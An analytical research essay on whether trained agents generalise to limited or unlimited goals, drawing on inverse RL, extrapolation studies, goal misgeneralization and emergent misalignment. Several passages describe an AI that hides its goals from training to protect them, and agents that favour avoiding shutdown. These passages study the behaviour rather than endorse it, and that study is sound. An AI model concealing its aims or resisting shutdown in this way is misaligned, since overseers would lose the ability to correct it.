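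*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) shows that the risks an agent takes only partly determine its utility function, and that observing the agent in several environments helps to narrow it down. For the unit collector, each gamble with new odds rules out more possible limits, provided we know what the agent believes the odds to be.

### Failed attempts

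An agent that wants more than the room contains can create its own gamble by looking for more. Suppose it can search behind the walls for a hidden store, but the search takes time, so it finishes with 38 units instead of 40 if it finds nothing. The agent believes with probability q that a store of 5,000 units exists.

With a limit of 50, searching is worth 38 + 12q, which exceeds 40 only if q is more than one in six. With a limit of one million or no limit, it is worth 38 + 5,000q, which exceeds 40 if q is more than one in 2,500. If the agent puts q at 1%, it will search under either of the looser goals but not under the limit of 50.

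The training rooms have no hidden stores, so agents that search for them score 38, while the others score 40. Training now favours the limit of 50 over the looser goals, even if the designer wanted no limit and wrote none into the reward. The proof about the designer's limit still holds, but the learned goals no longer score equally because searching lowers the score.

However, a tighter limit is not the only change that would stop the searching. The agent could also learn that these rooms have no hidden stores. If it starts out treating every success rate as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, it will estimate the chance of success at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. An agent with a limit of 50 would then give up after five failures, and an unlimited agent after about 2,500. Or the agent could form a habit of not searching rooms that look like these. All three changes leave the agent with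 40 units and the full reward, so the training algorithm has nothing more to correct. The difference appears only in a later room with 5,000 units in plain view, where an agent whose limit has fallen to 50 stops at 50 and the others take everything.

In some networks, the gradient changes a belief rather than a limit. Suppose a network stores a limit m of one million and a separate estimate q of 1%, and searches more often the more it expects to gain. Searching would stop being worthwhile only if m fell to 238, since 38 + 0.01 × (238 − 38) = 40. The imagined store holds only 5,000 units, so reducing m slightly from one million makes no difference, and the gradient with respect to m is zero. Reducing q slightly does make searching less attractive, so training lowers q and leaves m at one million. Penalising failed attempts therefore teaches this agent only when not to try. If the limit were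 gradual, a smaller k would also make searching less attractive, so the penalty could tighten the limit a little.

Joe Carlsmith describes an agent of this kind in a thought experiment from *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. A trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, while a machine alters the altruist's brain to reinforce good stacking. If the altruist feels trapped, he may still decide not to try to escape, because the attempt would fail and might change his brain more than stacking would. He then stacks bricks as well as he can, and his altruistic aims never show in his behaviour.

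Carlsmith doubts that the altruist's aims would survive such a long period intact. Habits, tastes and values are probably entangled in a brain, so the altruist might come to love well-stacked bricks for their own sake. Thousands of penalised searches might similarly weaken an agent's desire for more units, but the reward doesn't ensure that they would, or that the desire would settle at a limit of 50.

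### Limits in time

A goal can also extend beyond the training episode, but the reward can reveal this only if the agent has a chance to give up units now to get units later.

Such a trade need not involve unusually large totals. Suppose some rooms hold 10 units and others 40, and an agent in a room of 40 can give up 10 units to ensure that its next room holds 40 rather than 10. An agent whose goal covers only the current episode refuses and scores 40. An agent whose goal is to maximize its units over all time accepts, because it gives up 10 units to gain 30. If the training algorithm scores each episode separately, accepting the trade lowers the agent's score by 10 points, so training makes accepting less common.

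*Scheming AIs* proposes training on trades like this one, using gold coins. Carlsmith also thinks that a model with goals reaching beyond the episode will often lose some reward even when nobody deliberately tests for such goals. In one example, a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. It instead writes a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it thinks this makes an eventual solution more likely, and so it scores badly.

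To build a proper test, a designer has to know how far ahead the training algorithm rewards the agent for planning. Carlsmith calls this period the "incentivized episode" and warns that it may not match the unit that developers call an episode. In his example, an agent can take one point today or give ten points to tomorrow's agent. If each day is an episode, an algorithm that counts only rewards from the current episode should teach the agent to take the point, and the policy gradient method described earlier does. But Carlsmith reports an experiment by Krueger and colleagues with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. Two of the five agents he shows learned to give almost 90% of the time. An agent that usually gives also usually starts its day with ten points from the day before, so the estimated value of giving can stay high.

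If the unit collector's training had a similar effect, accepting the trade might raise its estimated value instead of lowering it, and the test would strengthen the goal it was supposed to remove.

The trade is also a poor test of an agent that knows it is in training. Accepting gains the agent 20 units over the two episodes. But the agent may expect that accepting has a probability r of leading the training algorithm to change its goal, which would lose it F units it could have collected later. It does better to refuse if r × F is more than 20. If F is one million, any risk above one in 50,000 is enough. If the agent wants at most 50 more units, F is at most 50, and the risk would have to exceed 40%. So the agents with the most to gain from later episodes have the strongest reason to hide this by refusing.

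A model that understands that it is in training may refuse a trade to protect its goal, and its refusal then looks the same as a lack of interest in later episodes. *Scheming AIs* is therefore more optimistic about trades offered before a model understands this.

A hidden goal can also change during training. Carlsmith, crediting the point to Katja Grace, observes that once a model performs well in training only to protect some later aim, the content of that aim no longer affects its performance. Training could turn a secret desire for paperclips into one for staples without reducing the model's reward. The same would apply to limits. If an agent gives the answers its trainers want only to be free later, even a training set full of gambles would not determine whether it wants 5,000 units later or an unlimited number.

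### Predicting an agent in new conditions

These tests all require the observer to know something about what the agent believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt work out which decisions an observer without that knowledge can rule out when conditions differ from those in training. They assume the agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer knows the training data but not the rest of the agent's model.

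One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the training data, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. The second treatment works for all of these patients, and the first works for only half of them. The AI must then treat patients who take another drug, which sets their blood pressure to the high level. The training data do not rule out either choice, even though the second treatment seems the obvious one. This is because the drug also raises blood pressure in the 60% of patients who would not otherwise have high blood pressure, and the AI may believe that they respond differently.

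Utility in the paper runs from 0 to 1, so the difference in expected utility between two decisions lies between −1 and 1. When the new condition fixes a variable at some value z, as in the medical example, the lowest advantage that one decision can have over another, given the data, is

P(z and success with the first) + P(z and failure with the second) − 1

The observer can rule out the second decision only if this number is above zero. It is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 for the second treatment's advantage over the first, and −0.8 for the first's advantage over the second. The AI could therefore believe that either treatment is better.

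For the unit collector, z could be the condition that a room holds more than 40 units. As these large rooms become rarer in training, both probabilities approach zero and the bound approaches −1, its lowest possible value. The data then do not constrain what the agent will do in a large room. Even if one decision always succeeded in large rooms and the other always failed, the observer could not rule out the second unless large rooms made up more than half of the training data.

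The requirement is this strict because the formula allows for hidden factors that affect both the new condition and the outcome. For example, patients who naturally have high blood pressure may differ from those who get it from a drug. Designers who choose room sizes at random know that no such factor links a room's size to anything else in it, so they can learn much more from a few large rooms than the formula suggests. The paper shows that even partial knowledge of this kind narrows the range. Data from several environments can also narrow it.

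An agent that knows only that something will change is even harder to predict. If someone tells the unit collector that future rooms will be different but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, no matter what the training data contain. The agent might expect rooms with more units, or rooms where units are worthless.

All these bounds assume that the observer knows the agent's utility. If the agent's actual utility has no known relation to the one the observer measured, the behaviour in training again rules out nothing. A partial relation helps somewhat. In the medical example, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82 if the AI's own notion of health is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the measured one is. For the unit collector, even perfect agreement in training doesn't help, because that agreement doesn't cover rooms with more than 40 units.

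### When the limit binds

Training under a limit that does bind would reveal the limit but conceal something else. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies an observer who tries to infer an expert's reward function by watching the expert act under safety constraints that the observer knows. The expert gets a bonus for varying its actions, so it chooses better actions more often, but not always. The observer can therefore learn something about how much better those actions are from how often the expert chooses them.

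In the simplest example, the expert repeatedly chooses between two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a constraint, it would choose the second action 88% of the time, and the observer could calculate from that frequency that the rewards differ by 2. If a constraint forbids the expert from choosing the second action more than 75% of the time, the expert chooses it exactly 75% of the time. An unconstrained expert would do the same if the rewards differed by 1.10, but a constrained expert would do so for any difference of 1.10 or more, because a higher reward for the second action can't raise its frequency above 75%.

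If the difference is only 0.5, the expert chooses the second action 62% of the time and the constraint is slack. An observer can then recover the 0.5 exactly, but one who didn't already know the constraint would learn only that it permits at least 62%. When the constraint binds, the observer can't tell how much more often the agent would choose the second action without it.

The unit collector's training rooms have both problems, because each room holds only 40 units and the agent runs out before it reaches its own limit. Adding a rule against taking more than 30 wouldn't reveal how many more the agent wants, because an agent that slightly wants a thirty-first unit and one that wants a million more would both stop at 30 as long as someone enforced the rule.

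An observer who ignores a binding constraint can make bad predictions once the constraint is removed. In the example with two actions, such an observer would infer a reward difference of 1.10 and expect the expert to keep choosing the second action 75% of the time, but the frequency would rise to 88%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with the kind of bonus used in the example, an inferred reward function reliably predicts behaviour under new constraints and slightly different dynamics only if it matches the true one up to an added constant. If the observer allows every possible reward function and the environment has more than one state, the data are never enough to determine the reward function that precisely.

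The observer can learn more by assuming that the reward is a combination of a few known features. If those features are distinct enough from the constraint's costs and from the reward changes that never affect behaviour, the data determine the reward exactly. The calculation with a price of 0.95 relied on a similar assumption. If an agent's goal follows the exponential formula and it stops at 5.1 units, then k = 100. Without the formula, the agent could have any limit above 5.1 units, or no limit at all.

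## How do trained networks behave beyond the range of their training?

The proof that the three candidate goals earn the same reward does not show what a real network will do with the forty-first unit. Experiments suggest that agents often keep their skills outside the training range, but that networks differ in how they extend what they have learned to value. The result can depend on the network's components, the form in which it receives the count, and the random seed.

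The closest experiment, Tree Gridworld, has a limit that did not constrain the agent at first but later did. The others concern prediction, language or the scope of a behaviour. None of these experiments isolates a limit on an amount that was never reached during training, so they apply to the unit collector only by analogy.

### Tree Gridworld

Shah and colleagues built Tree Gridworld in 2022. It is a grid of 10 by 10 cells that at first holds an agent and ten trees. The agent sees the whole grid and earns one point for each tree it chops. A chopped tree disappears, but whenever fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one may sprout in a random empty cell. The chance of this at each step is

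max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

where n is the number of trees standing. The formula gives 0.3 for ten trees, but it applies only when at least one tree is missing, so the highest rate in practice is about 0.29, with nine trees. The chance falls to about 0.22 with five trees and 0.09 with one. With none, it is one in a million.

If we ignore walking time, an agent that keeps nine trees standing can earn about 0.29 points per step indefinitely, or ten points every 35 steps. An agent that clears the grid gets ten points quickly, but then earns only about one point per million steps. The best policy is therefore to chop sustainably and hold back when trees are scarce.

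An agent that chops only one tree every ten steps doesn't need to hold back, because trees regrow faster than it chops them whenever at least two are standing. The grid stays nearly full, and the agent would earn more by chopping faster. But an agent that chops one tree every three steps cuts them down faster than they regrow, however many are standing. Each lost tree slows regrowth further, until the grid is empty.

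The agent learned while it acted, and nobody reset the grid. The researchers ran 256 copies of the grid at once with the same policy for efficiency. They treated everything the agent had experienced so far as its training data, so each new situation tested what the agent had learned by then.

To find out how the policy behaved when trees were scarce, the researchers also ran it in episodes of 200 steps with a fixed number of trees, where every chopped tree reappeared at once. They called the resulting score "affinity". It is a linear scale on which 0 means the agent earns as much as it would by moving at random, and 1 means it earns as much as a policy of always heading for a tree. The measure is approximate because the trees in these episodes were placed at random, whereas the trees left over in the real grid tend to be far from the agent.

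At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so most copies held ten trees. As it learned to chop, its reward rose to a peak. By then it also chopped trees when only one to three were left, and it cleared most of the copies completely, which led to a long period of almost no reward. The agent then learned to leave the last one to three trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recovered. Eventually its affinity was close to zero with six trees or fewer and rose sharply at seven, and the copies usually held six to nine trees. The published graphs show one randomly chosen run, but runs with other seeds followed the same pattern.

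The one-in-a-million chance made this recovery possible. With all 256 copies bare, a tree sprouts in one of them about every 3,900 steps. If the agent leaves that tree alone, a second one grows after about 12 steps on average. When the researchers set the minimum chance to zero in other runs, the agent again drove the trees extinct and never recovered, because there were no trees left for it to apply anything it had learned from the collapse.

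Up to the peak, the experiment closely resembles the unit collector. A clumsy agent had to get better at chopping whether its goal was "chop sustainably" or "chop as fast as possible". The reward always encouraged this improvement, so it could not favour one goal over the other. The agent's behaviour among the last few trees also supports the argument's fourth premise, that an agent keeps pursuing some goal competently outside its training range. The agent had rarely seen so few trees early in training, but it neither froze nor wandered about when only a few remained.

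The similarity ends when the limit takes effect. In Tree Gridworld, leaving some trees standing earns more reward later, as when a farmer keeps back seed corn. Each tree is worth one point no matter how many the agent has already chopped, so even an agent with an unlimited goal should hold back. Once the agent was fast enough to empty the grid, it learned this restraint from the reward. A unit collector that stops at 50 gains nothing later by stopping, and if its training rooms never hold more than 40 units, it also can't learn to stop from its reward.

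Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens. Other researchers may also have trouble checking the tree gridworld example, because the original code is not public. In 2024 the project *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* rebuilt the environment from the published description and began training an agent in it, but left trying to reproduce the deforestation as a next step.

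### Competence in new situations

Shah and colleagues found another case they had not designed. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then paired it with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still navigated around obstacles as well as before. But it followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

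When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost the skills it had kept after the change of partner and got stuck near the top of the map. For the unit collector, a larger room of the familiar kind seems more like the change of partner, since it can still see and reach the units. But if its count appears on a display with room for only two digits, the hundredth unit might confuse it as badly as the inverted view confused the other agent.

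Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as j + o − 6. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, so the computer always asked two questions before it answered. They then gave Gopher expressions with zero to three unknowns.

With three unknowns, Gopher generally asked three questions, one more than in any of its examples. It also handled one unknown. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question. The examples fitted both that goal and the goal of asking only about unknowns.

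Gopher did not treat the largest number of questions in its examples as a cap, unlike a unit collector that stops at 40. However, the prompt also included an explicit statement that the computer asks for the values of any unknown variables, which favours asking a third question. The examples guided Gopher's answers without changing its weights, so the result may not apply to goals that a network acquires in training.

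### Continuing in a straight line

Even if the agent remains competent, its behaviour depends on how its network extends what it has learned about the value of units. Suppose part of the network predicts the value of holding n units, and the agent chooses actions that lead to high predicted values. Training covers only totals from 0 to 40, so predictions for larger totals are extrapolations.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks built from ReLUs, simple units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained the networks on curves such as squares, cosines and square roots, then tested them on inputs outside the training range. Almost as soon as the inputs left that range, the predictions became linear along directions leading away from the origin. In the thousands of random directions they checked, R², a measure of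 fit that equals 1 for a perfect straight line, was always above 0.99.

Any ReLU network becomes linear far enough out in any direction, because its units stop switching on or off and each further step in that direction changes the output by the same amount. Xu and colleagues found that this usually happens close to the training data. For two-layer networks, they proved that the slope quickly approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes a network of infinite width that learns in infinitely small steps, but they found the same pattern in experiments with ordinary networks of various sizes.

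If the unit collector's network continues with a slope of one, it will assign 400 points to 400 units and a million points to a million units. The agent then has no limit, even if the designer wrote a limit of 50 into the reward.

A gradual limit may work no better. Suppose the value of units follows the exponential formula with k = 100, so that it can never exceed 100 points. A network that learned this curve perfectly up to 40 units and then continued in a straight line would value 400 units at 274 points, while the formula gives only 98. In the training data, each additional unit was worth less than the one before, but the network would value every unit past 40 equally.

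A limit of 30 is different because it takes effect within the training range. The value is flat between 30 and 40 units, so a network that continues with the same slope will value 400 units no more than 30. ReLU networks can therefore preserve a limit that took effect during training, but if the training data follow a straight line up to 40, nothing in them would lead the network to bend at 50.

A network may extend a linear function with the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network will extend a linear function correctly if its training data lie in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when they trained networks on data in which some inputs were always negative or one input never changed. An agent never holds a negative number of units, so its data don't meet the condition. Its network might add 0.8 or 1.2 points for each unit above 40 instead of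 one. Either slope still gives an unlimited goal, and only a slope of zero or less would remove the agent's incentive to get more units.

Networks built from other components extrapolate differently. The tanh function, for example, is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. If a network's last hidden layer has a finite number of tanh neurons, its output has a maximum, so the value of units must level off somewhere. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could extend a tanh curve correctly only if the training range was wide enough. In rooms of 40 units, nothing in the data indicates where the value should level off, so the network's maximum need not be near 50.

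Most language models contain layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size and can also bound what later layers produce. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) examines how it affects extrapolation. A developer who chooses such a component to make training more reliable may unintentionally give the system a loose limit.

### Drifting towards a constant

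Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that when networks process images or text, their predictions often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best guess a network could make without using the input. If training penalises the square of each error, that guess is the average of the correct answers in the training data.

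The researchers tested networks on eight datasets. For example, they trained some networks on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same objects, and trained others on clear images and tested them on blurred or noisy ones. They measured how unfamiliar the new inputs were by how easily a simple classifier could tell them from the training inputs. In general, the more unfamiliar the inputs were, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant.

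They traced the drift to the way signals pass through the network. Training inputs produce internal signals in relatively few directions, and the weights come to respond mainly to those. The signals from an unfamiliar image largely miss these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the numbers each layer adds regardless of the input. In trained networks, the biases produce roughly the best constant guess.

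Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make a network more cautious. The network chose one of ten labels for an image or abstained, and it earned 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A label that is right for a tenth of the images earns −3.5 on average, so a network that reverts to these averages will abstain. Networks that predicted the reward for each choice abstained more often as the images became stranger. Ordinary classifiers, trained only to name the right label, almost never abstained, although they scored about as well on familiar images.

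The same drift could limit the unit collector or leave it unlimited, depending on what its network predicts. Suppose the network predicts the value of each total, and the totals in training were spread evenly from 0 to 40. Its predictions for very unfamiliar totals then drift towards 20. The agent may value a total of 400 less than a total of 40 and stop somewhere in between, even though the designer didn't choose that point and the reward doesn't specify it.

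If the network instead predicts the reward for each action, the drift does not make the agent stop. In training, picking up a unit within reach always earned one point and leaving it earned none. The best constant guesses are therefore 1 for picking up and 0 for leaving, and an agent that relies on them will take every unit it can reach.

Many agents have a network that directly outputs the probability of each action. The best constant output for such a network is the mix of actions in the training data, perhaps 80% steps and 20% pick-ups. An agent that reverted to this mix would move about aimlessly, and asking what limit its goal had would make little sense. Kang and colleagues did not test agents that act over many steps, and they left methods such as policy gradients to later work.

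### Extreme inputs and unfamiliar inputs

The two findings are compatible because the inputs leave the training range in different ways. Xu and colleagues moved inputs further along a given direction, so the signal grew. Kang and colleagues used unfamiliar kinds of images, whose signals weakened.

Outside its training range, a very small network can either continue a straight line or return its average training output, depending on which input changes. Suppose a network has two inputs and its output is 20 plus half of the first. In training, the first input is spread evenly between −40 and 40, so the average output is 20. The second input is always zero in training and has a weight of zero. If the first input rises to 400 while the second stays at zero, the output is 220, which continues the straight line. If the second input is 400 and the first is zero, the output is 20, the training average.

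One of Kang and colleagues' exceptions fits this explanation. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs. Its estimates drifted towards the constant when they blurred the faces, but rose away from it when they added speckled noise. They suggest the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise was an extreme value of a feature the network already used, so the signal grew instead of fading.

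If a unit collector receives its total as a number, 400 is an extreme value of a familiar input, so the straight-line result is more relevant. An agent that sees its units through a camera is harder to predict, because its network might treat a heap of 400 as a larger version of a heap of 40 or as something unlike anything in its training.

A language-model agent would probably read its total as text. It has seen the number 400 many times in other contexts, even if it has never held 400 units, so the total is not clearly extreme or unfamiliar. Its behavior may depend more on what it learned from those contexts than on how ReLUs extrapolate, but neither study tested this.

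### Different seeds, different networks

Networks with the same design and training data can extrapolate differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

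On new examples of the same kind, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. On another type, in which a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates the subject from its verb, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

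Regardless of seed, however, every network scored below 5% on pairs such as "the senators were helped by the managers" and "the senators helped the managers". They all tended to treat sentences with the same words as having the same meaning. An untested limit could likewise vary from seed to seed, or it could come out the same every time and still be wrong.

McCoy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that is closer to the unit collector, because its training data fitted two rules equally well. The experimenters trained 100 networks of each of six types. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while in others some networks strongly preferred one rule and some the other. All the networks had the same training data, so the type of network determined how much the seed affected which rule was learned.

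McCoy and colleagues think BERT's training can reach many equally attractive solutions, so small accidents early in training decide which one it reaches. Later work supports a version of this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the BERTs that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins. These are regions of good solutions with worse ones between them, so a network that settles in one is unlikely to move to the other.

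The unit collector's limit might not settle in this way, because weight decay or random noise can keep changing a stored stopping point above 40 without lowering the reward. Two networks with different limits might therefore become more alike or less alike as training continues.

Larger networks can vary more between training runs than smaller ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on paraphrase recognition. After allowing for chance in the choice of test examples, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was about 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The larger model's runs therefore differed appreciably even on sentences similar to those in its training data.

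If seeds do affect the limit, testing a few agents may not reveal that some have no limit. Suppose one seed in ten produces a unit collector with no limit. A designer who trains five agents and tests each in a room of 60 units then has a 59% chance of seeing all five stop at 50, even though a sixth agent from the same process could take everything.

### Narrow and general solutions

More recent experiments with language models concern limits on scope. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect under a range of conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before they answer.

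Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, investigated why the harmful behaviour spreads. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Every example was about medicine, so training never directly tested whether the model limited its bad advice to that subject. Afterwards the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

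The researchers found it surprisingly hard to train a model that gave bad advice only on medicine. They first mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the misalignment spread even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When they diluted the bad advice enough to stop this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers to non-medical questions. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

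The penalty enforced the limit on scope during training. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples, the models lost the limit they had learned and went back to giving misaligned answers in general. This suggests that the unit collector might also lose a limit of 50, even after some training in large rooms, if it then trained for a long time in rooms of 40 units.

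This comparison has a serious weakness, because the general solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one, with smaller changes to the weights. It also lost less accuracy when the researchers added noise to the weights. Ordinary training pressure could therefore explain why the models did not keep the narrow solution. The unit collector's training need not exert that pressure, because its tight and loose limits earn the same reward.

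In the discussion of the post, one participant suggested that the narrow solution fits worse because a model that gives bad advice only on medicine has to recognise medical questions. It does badly on the training data whenever it fails to recognise one, whereas a model that always gives bad advice can't make this mistake. Another participant doubted this, because language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical.

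Similar mistakes could lead training to penalise a tight limit, even one the agent never reaches. Suppose the unit collector's count has a random error with a standard deviation of five units. An agent with a limit of 50 that holds 39 units will believe it has at least 50 about 1.4% of the time, and will then leave the last unit behind. An agent with a limit of 100 will almost never do so. Training can therefore favour a limit of 100 over one of 50, or teach the agent to count better. It still won't favour any one of 100, one million and no limit over the others, because none of these causes a noticeable number of mistakes below 40.

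Soligo and colleagues also found that a model can contain the general solution without showing it. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The penalty had suppressed the misalignment without removing it, because it appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that training had made to the weights. An agent that stops at 50 in a test room might similarly resume collecting after a small amount of further training.

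The robustness of these effects is still in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow training but found it much more fragile than earlier work had implied. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, models could again become misaligned and be realigned repeatedly.

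A test of the unit collector could mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent in a larger room stops at 50 units, after about as many steps as its training episodes lasted. It may have learned to stop after that many steps rather than at 50 units. A test that gives the agent more time, or places the units closer together, could distinguish the two.

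## Are limited or unlimited goals the likelier result?

Experiments with small networks and retrained language models do not settle what a more capable system would do about a limit it never reached in training. So researchers have argued from more general considerations, such as how many goals fit the training data, how simple those goals are and what the system learned before it was trained with rewards. None of these arguments shows that either unlimited or limited goals are likelier for every kind of system. Most were made about related questions, such as whether an AI system would resist shutdown, and need some adapting to apply to limits on goals.

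### Counting the goals that fit

Krakovna and Kramar prove the most precise result of this kind. Their agent reaches a state it never visited in training, where it can shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to a final state whose reward counts only once. The other actions lead to further new states, some of which the agent can revisit repeatedly. Goals compatible with training can assign any rewards to the new states, and the question is how many of these goals favour shutting down.

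Suppose the agent can reach three rest areas and stay in any of them for ever, and that staying is worth ten times the reward for a single visit. One training-compatible goal assigns 8 points to shutdown and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the rest areas. An agent with this goal shuts down, because staying in the best rest area is worth only 5 points. If we swap the 8 with the 0.5, staying in the first rest area is worth 80 points and shutdown only 0.5, so the agent avoids shutdown. Swapping the 8 with the 0.3 or the 0.1 has the same effect. The three new goals are also training-compatible, because the swaps change only the rewards of states the agent never visited in training.

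No two of these swaps produce the same goal, so for each goal that favours shutdown, at least three favour avoiding it. With n states like the rest areas, at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. With 99 such states, that is at least 99% of goals.

Predicting a trained agent's behaviour from this count requires several assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training draws this goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible ones. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training. If rewards could be negative, for example because every step costs energy, many more goals might favour shutdown. The assumption of a uniform draw matters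 most. If the learner's inductive bias made each goal that favours shutdown a million times as likely as each of the others, the agent would almost certainly shut down despite the count of 99 to 1.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem gives no reason to expect the unit collector to want a fifty-first unit. The agent can pick up its fifty-first unit only once per episode, so that state is not one of the n states, but standing still with 50 units is, because the agent can do that indefinitely. A goal that gives a point for every step spent holding 50 units has a limit on units and still favours avoiding shutdown.

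We could instead count the unit collector's possible goals directly, but the answer depends on what we count. Suppose the candidates are every whole-number limit from 41 to one million, plus the goal with no limit. If each is equally likely, the goal almost certainly has a limit, but the chance that the limit is 100 or less is only 0.006%. If we treat each doubling of the limit as equally likely, that chance rises to about 9%. Now suppose a goal is a table that assigns either one point or nothing to each unit from the forty-first to the millionth. A typical table rewards about half a million of these units, and only one in 2^999,950 gives nothing for any unit after the fiftieth. If every table is equally likely, the agent will almost certainly still want more units after it has collected hundreds of thousands.

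Carlsmith's counting argument in *Scheming AIs* is deliberately looser. He argues that a very wide variety of goals would lead a system to scheme, whereas a goal that earns high reward without scheming has to be much more specific. He concludes that we should take scheming seriously, since we have no strong reason to think that training favours the specific goals. One could argue the same about limits, because a goal can continue past 40 units in many ways, only a few of which stop soon afterwards.

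Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that counting possible goals doesn't help predict which ones a network will learn through gradient descent, the method of repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error. Of the possible networks that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed. If counting were a good guide, trained networks would nearly always fail on new data, but they usually do well.

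Carlsmith replied with an example in which Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, Chinese seems the best guess. Suppose we then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting the options would have misled us about his leisure, but that tells us little about where he ate. Carlsmith also asked what should replace counting when we have no other evidence, such as when one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and there are no clues. He agreed that direct evidence about what gradient descent tends to produce should outweigh any count.

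Carlsmith's reply is reasonable where we know what to count. A city has a definite number of restaurants, but there is no agreed list of goals, and different lists for the unit collector lead to opposite answers. We also have some evidence about the learner's inductive biases. For example, the tendency of ReLU networks to continue in a straight line is a better guide to a small ReLU network's limit than any of these counts.

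### Simplicity

A bias towards simple goals seems to favour unlimited ones, because the limited goal min(n, 50) contains everything in the unlimited goal n, plus a number and a comparison. One common way to make this precise is to halve a goal's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. Writing 50 takes six binary digits, so the unlimited goal is 64 times as likely as one with a limit of exactly 50. Writing one million takes 20, so the unlimited goal is about a million times as likely as one with a limit of exactly one million.

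However, a designer who wanted a limit of 50 might also be content with 45 or 60. If we ignore the digits needed to encode the comparison, the 23 whole numbers from 41 to 63, which take six binary digits each, are together about a third as likely as no limit. The roughly half a million numbers that take 20 digits are together about half as likely as no limit. This bias therefore strongly favours no limit over any particular limit, but not over limits in general, and it doesn't favour tight limits as a group over loose ones.

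A goal that is short to write down may also not be simple for a network to represent. For example, a tanh network's output has a ceiling without any extra parts. Carlsmith considers simplicity arguments about scheming weak, partly because it is often unclear which notion of simplicity they use.

Redwood Research suggests another reason training might favour simple motives, which is that a single goal that applies in every context gets reinforced in more situations than one that applies in only a few. That would make a separate rule for stopping at 50 less likely, because the unit collector never uses it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a goal such as "collect enough for the order", which guides the collector in every room even if the order is always larger than the room's contents.

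A language model may need little extra learning to acquire a limited goal. It has to represent the idea of "enough" to predict recipes and shopping lists, so a goal that uses this idea only needs to connect to a concept the model already has. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a similar point about concepts such as helpfulness and honesty. Current systems understand these concepts very early, which makes the concepts more likely to structure their motives, although a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

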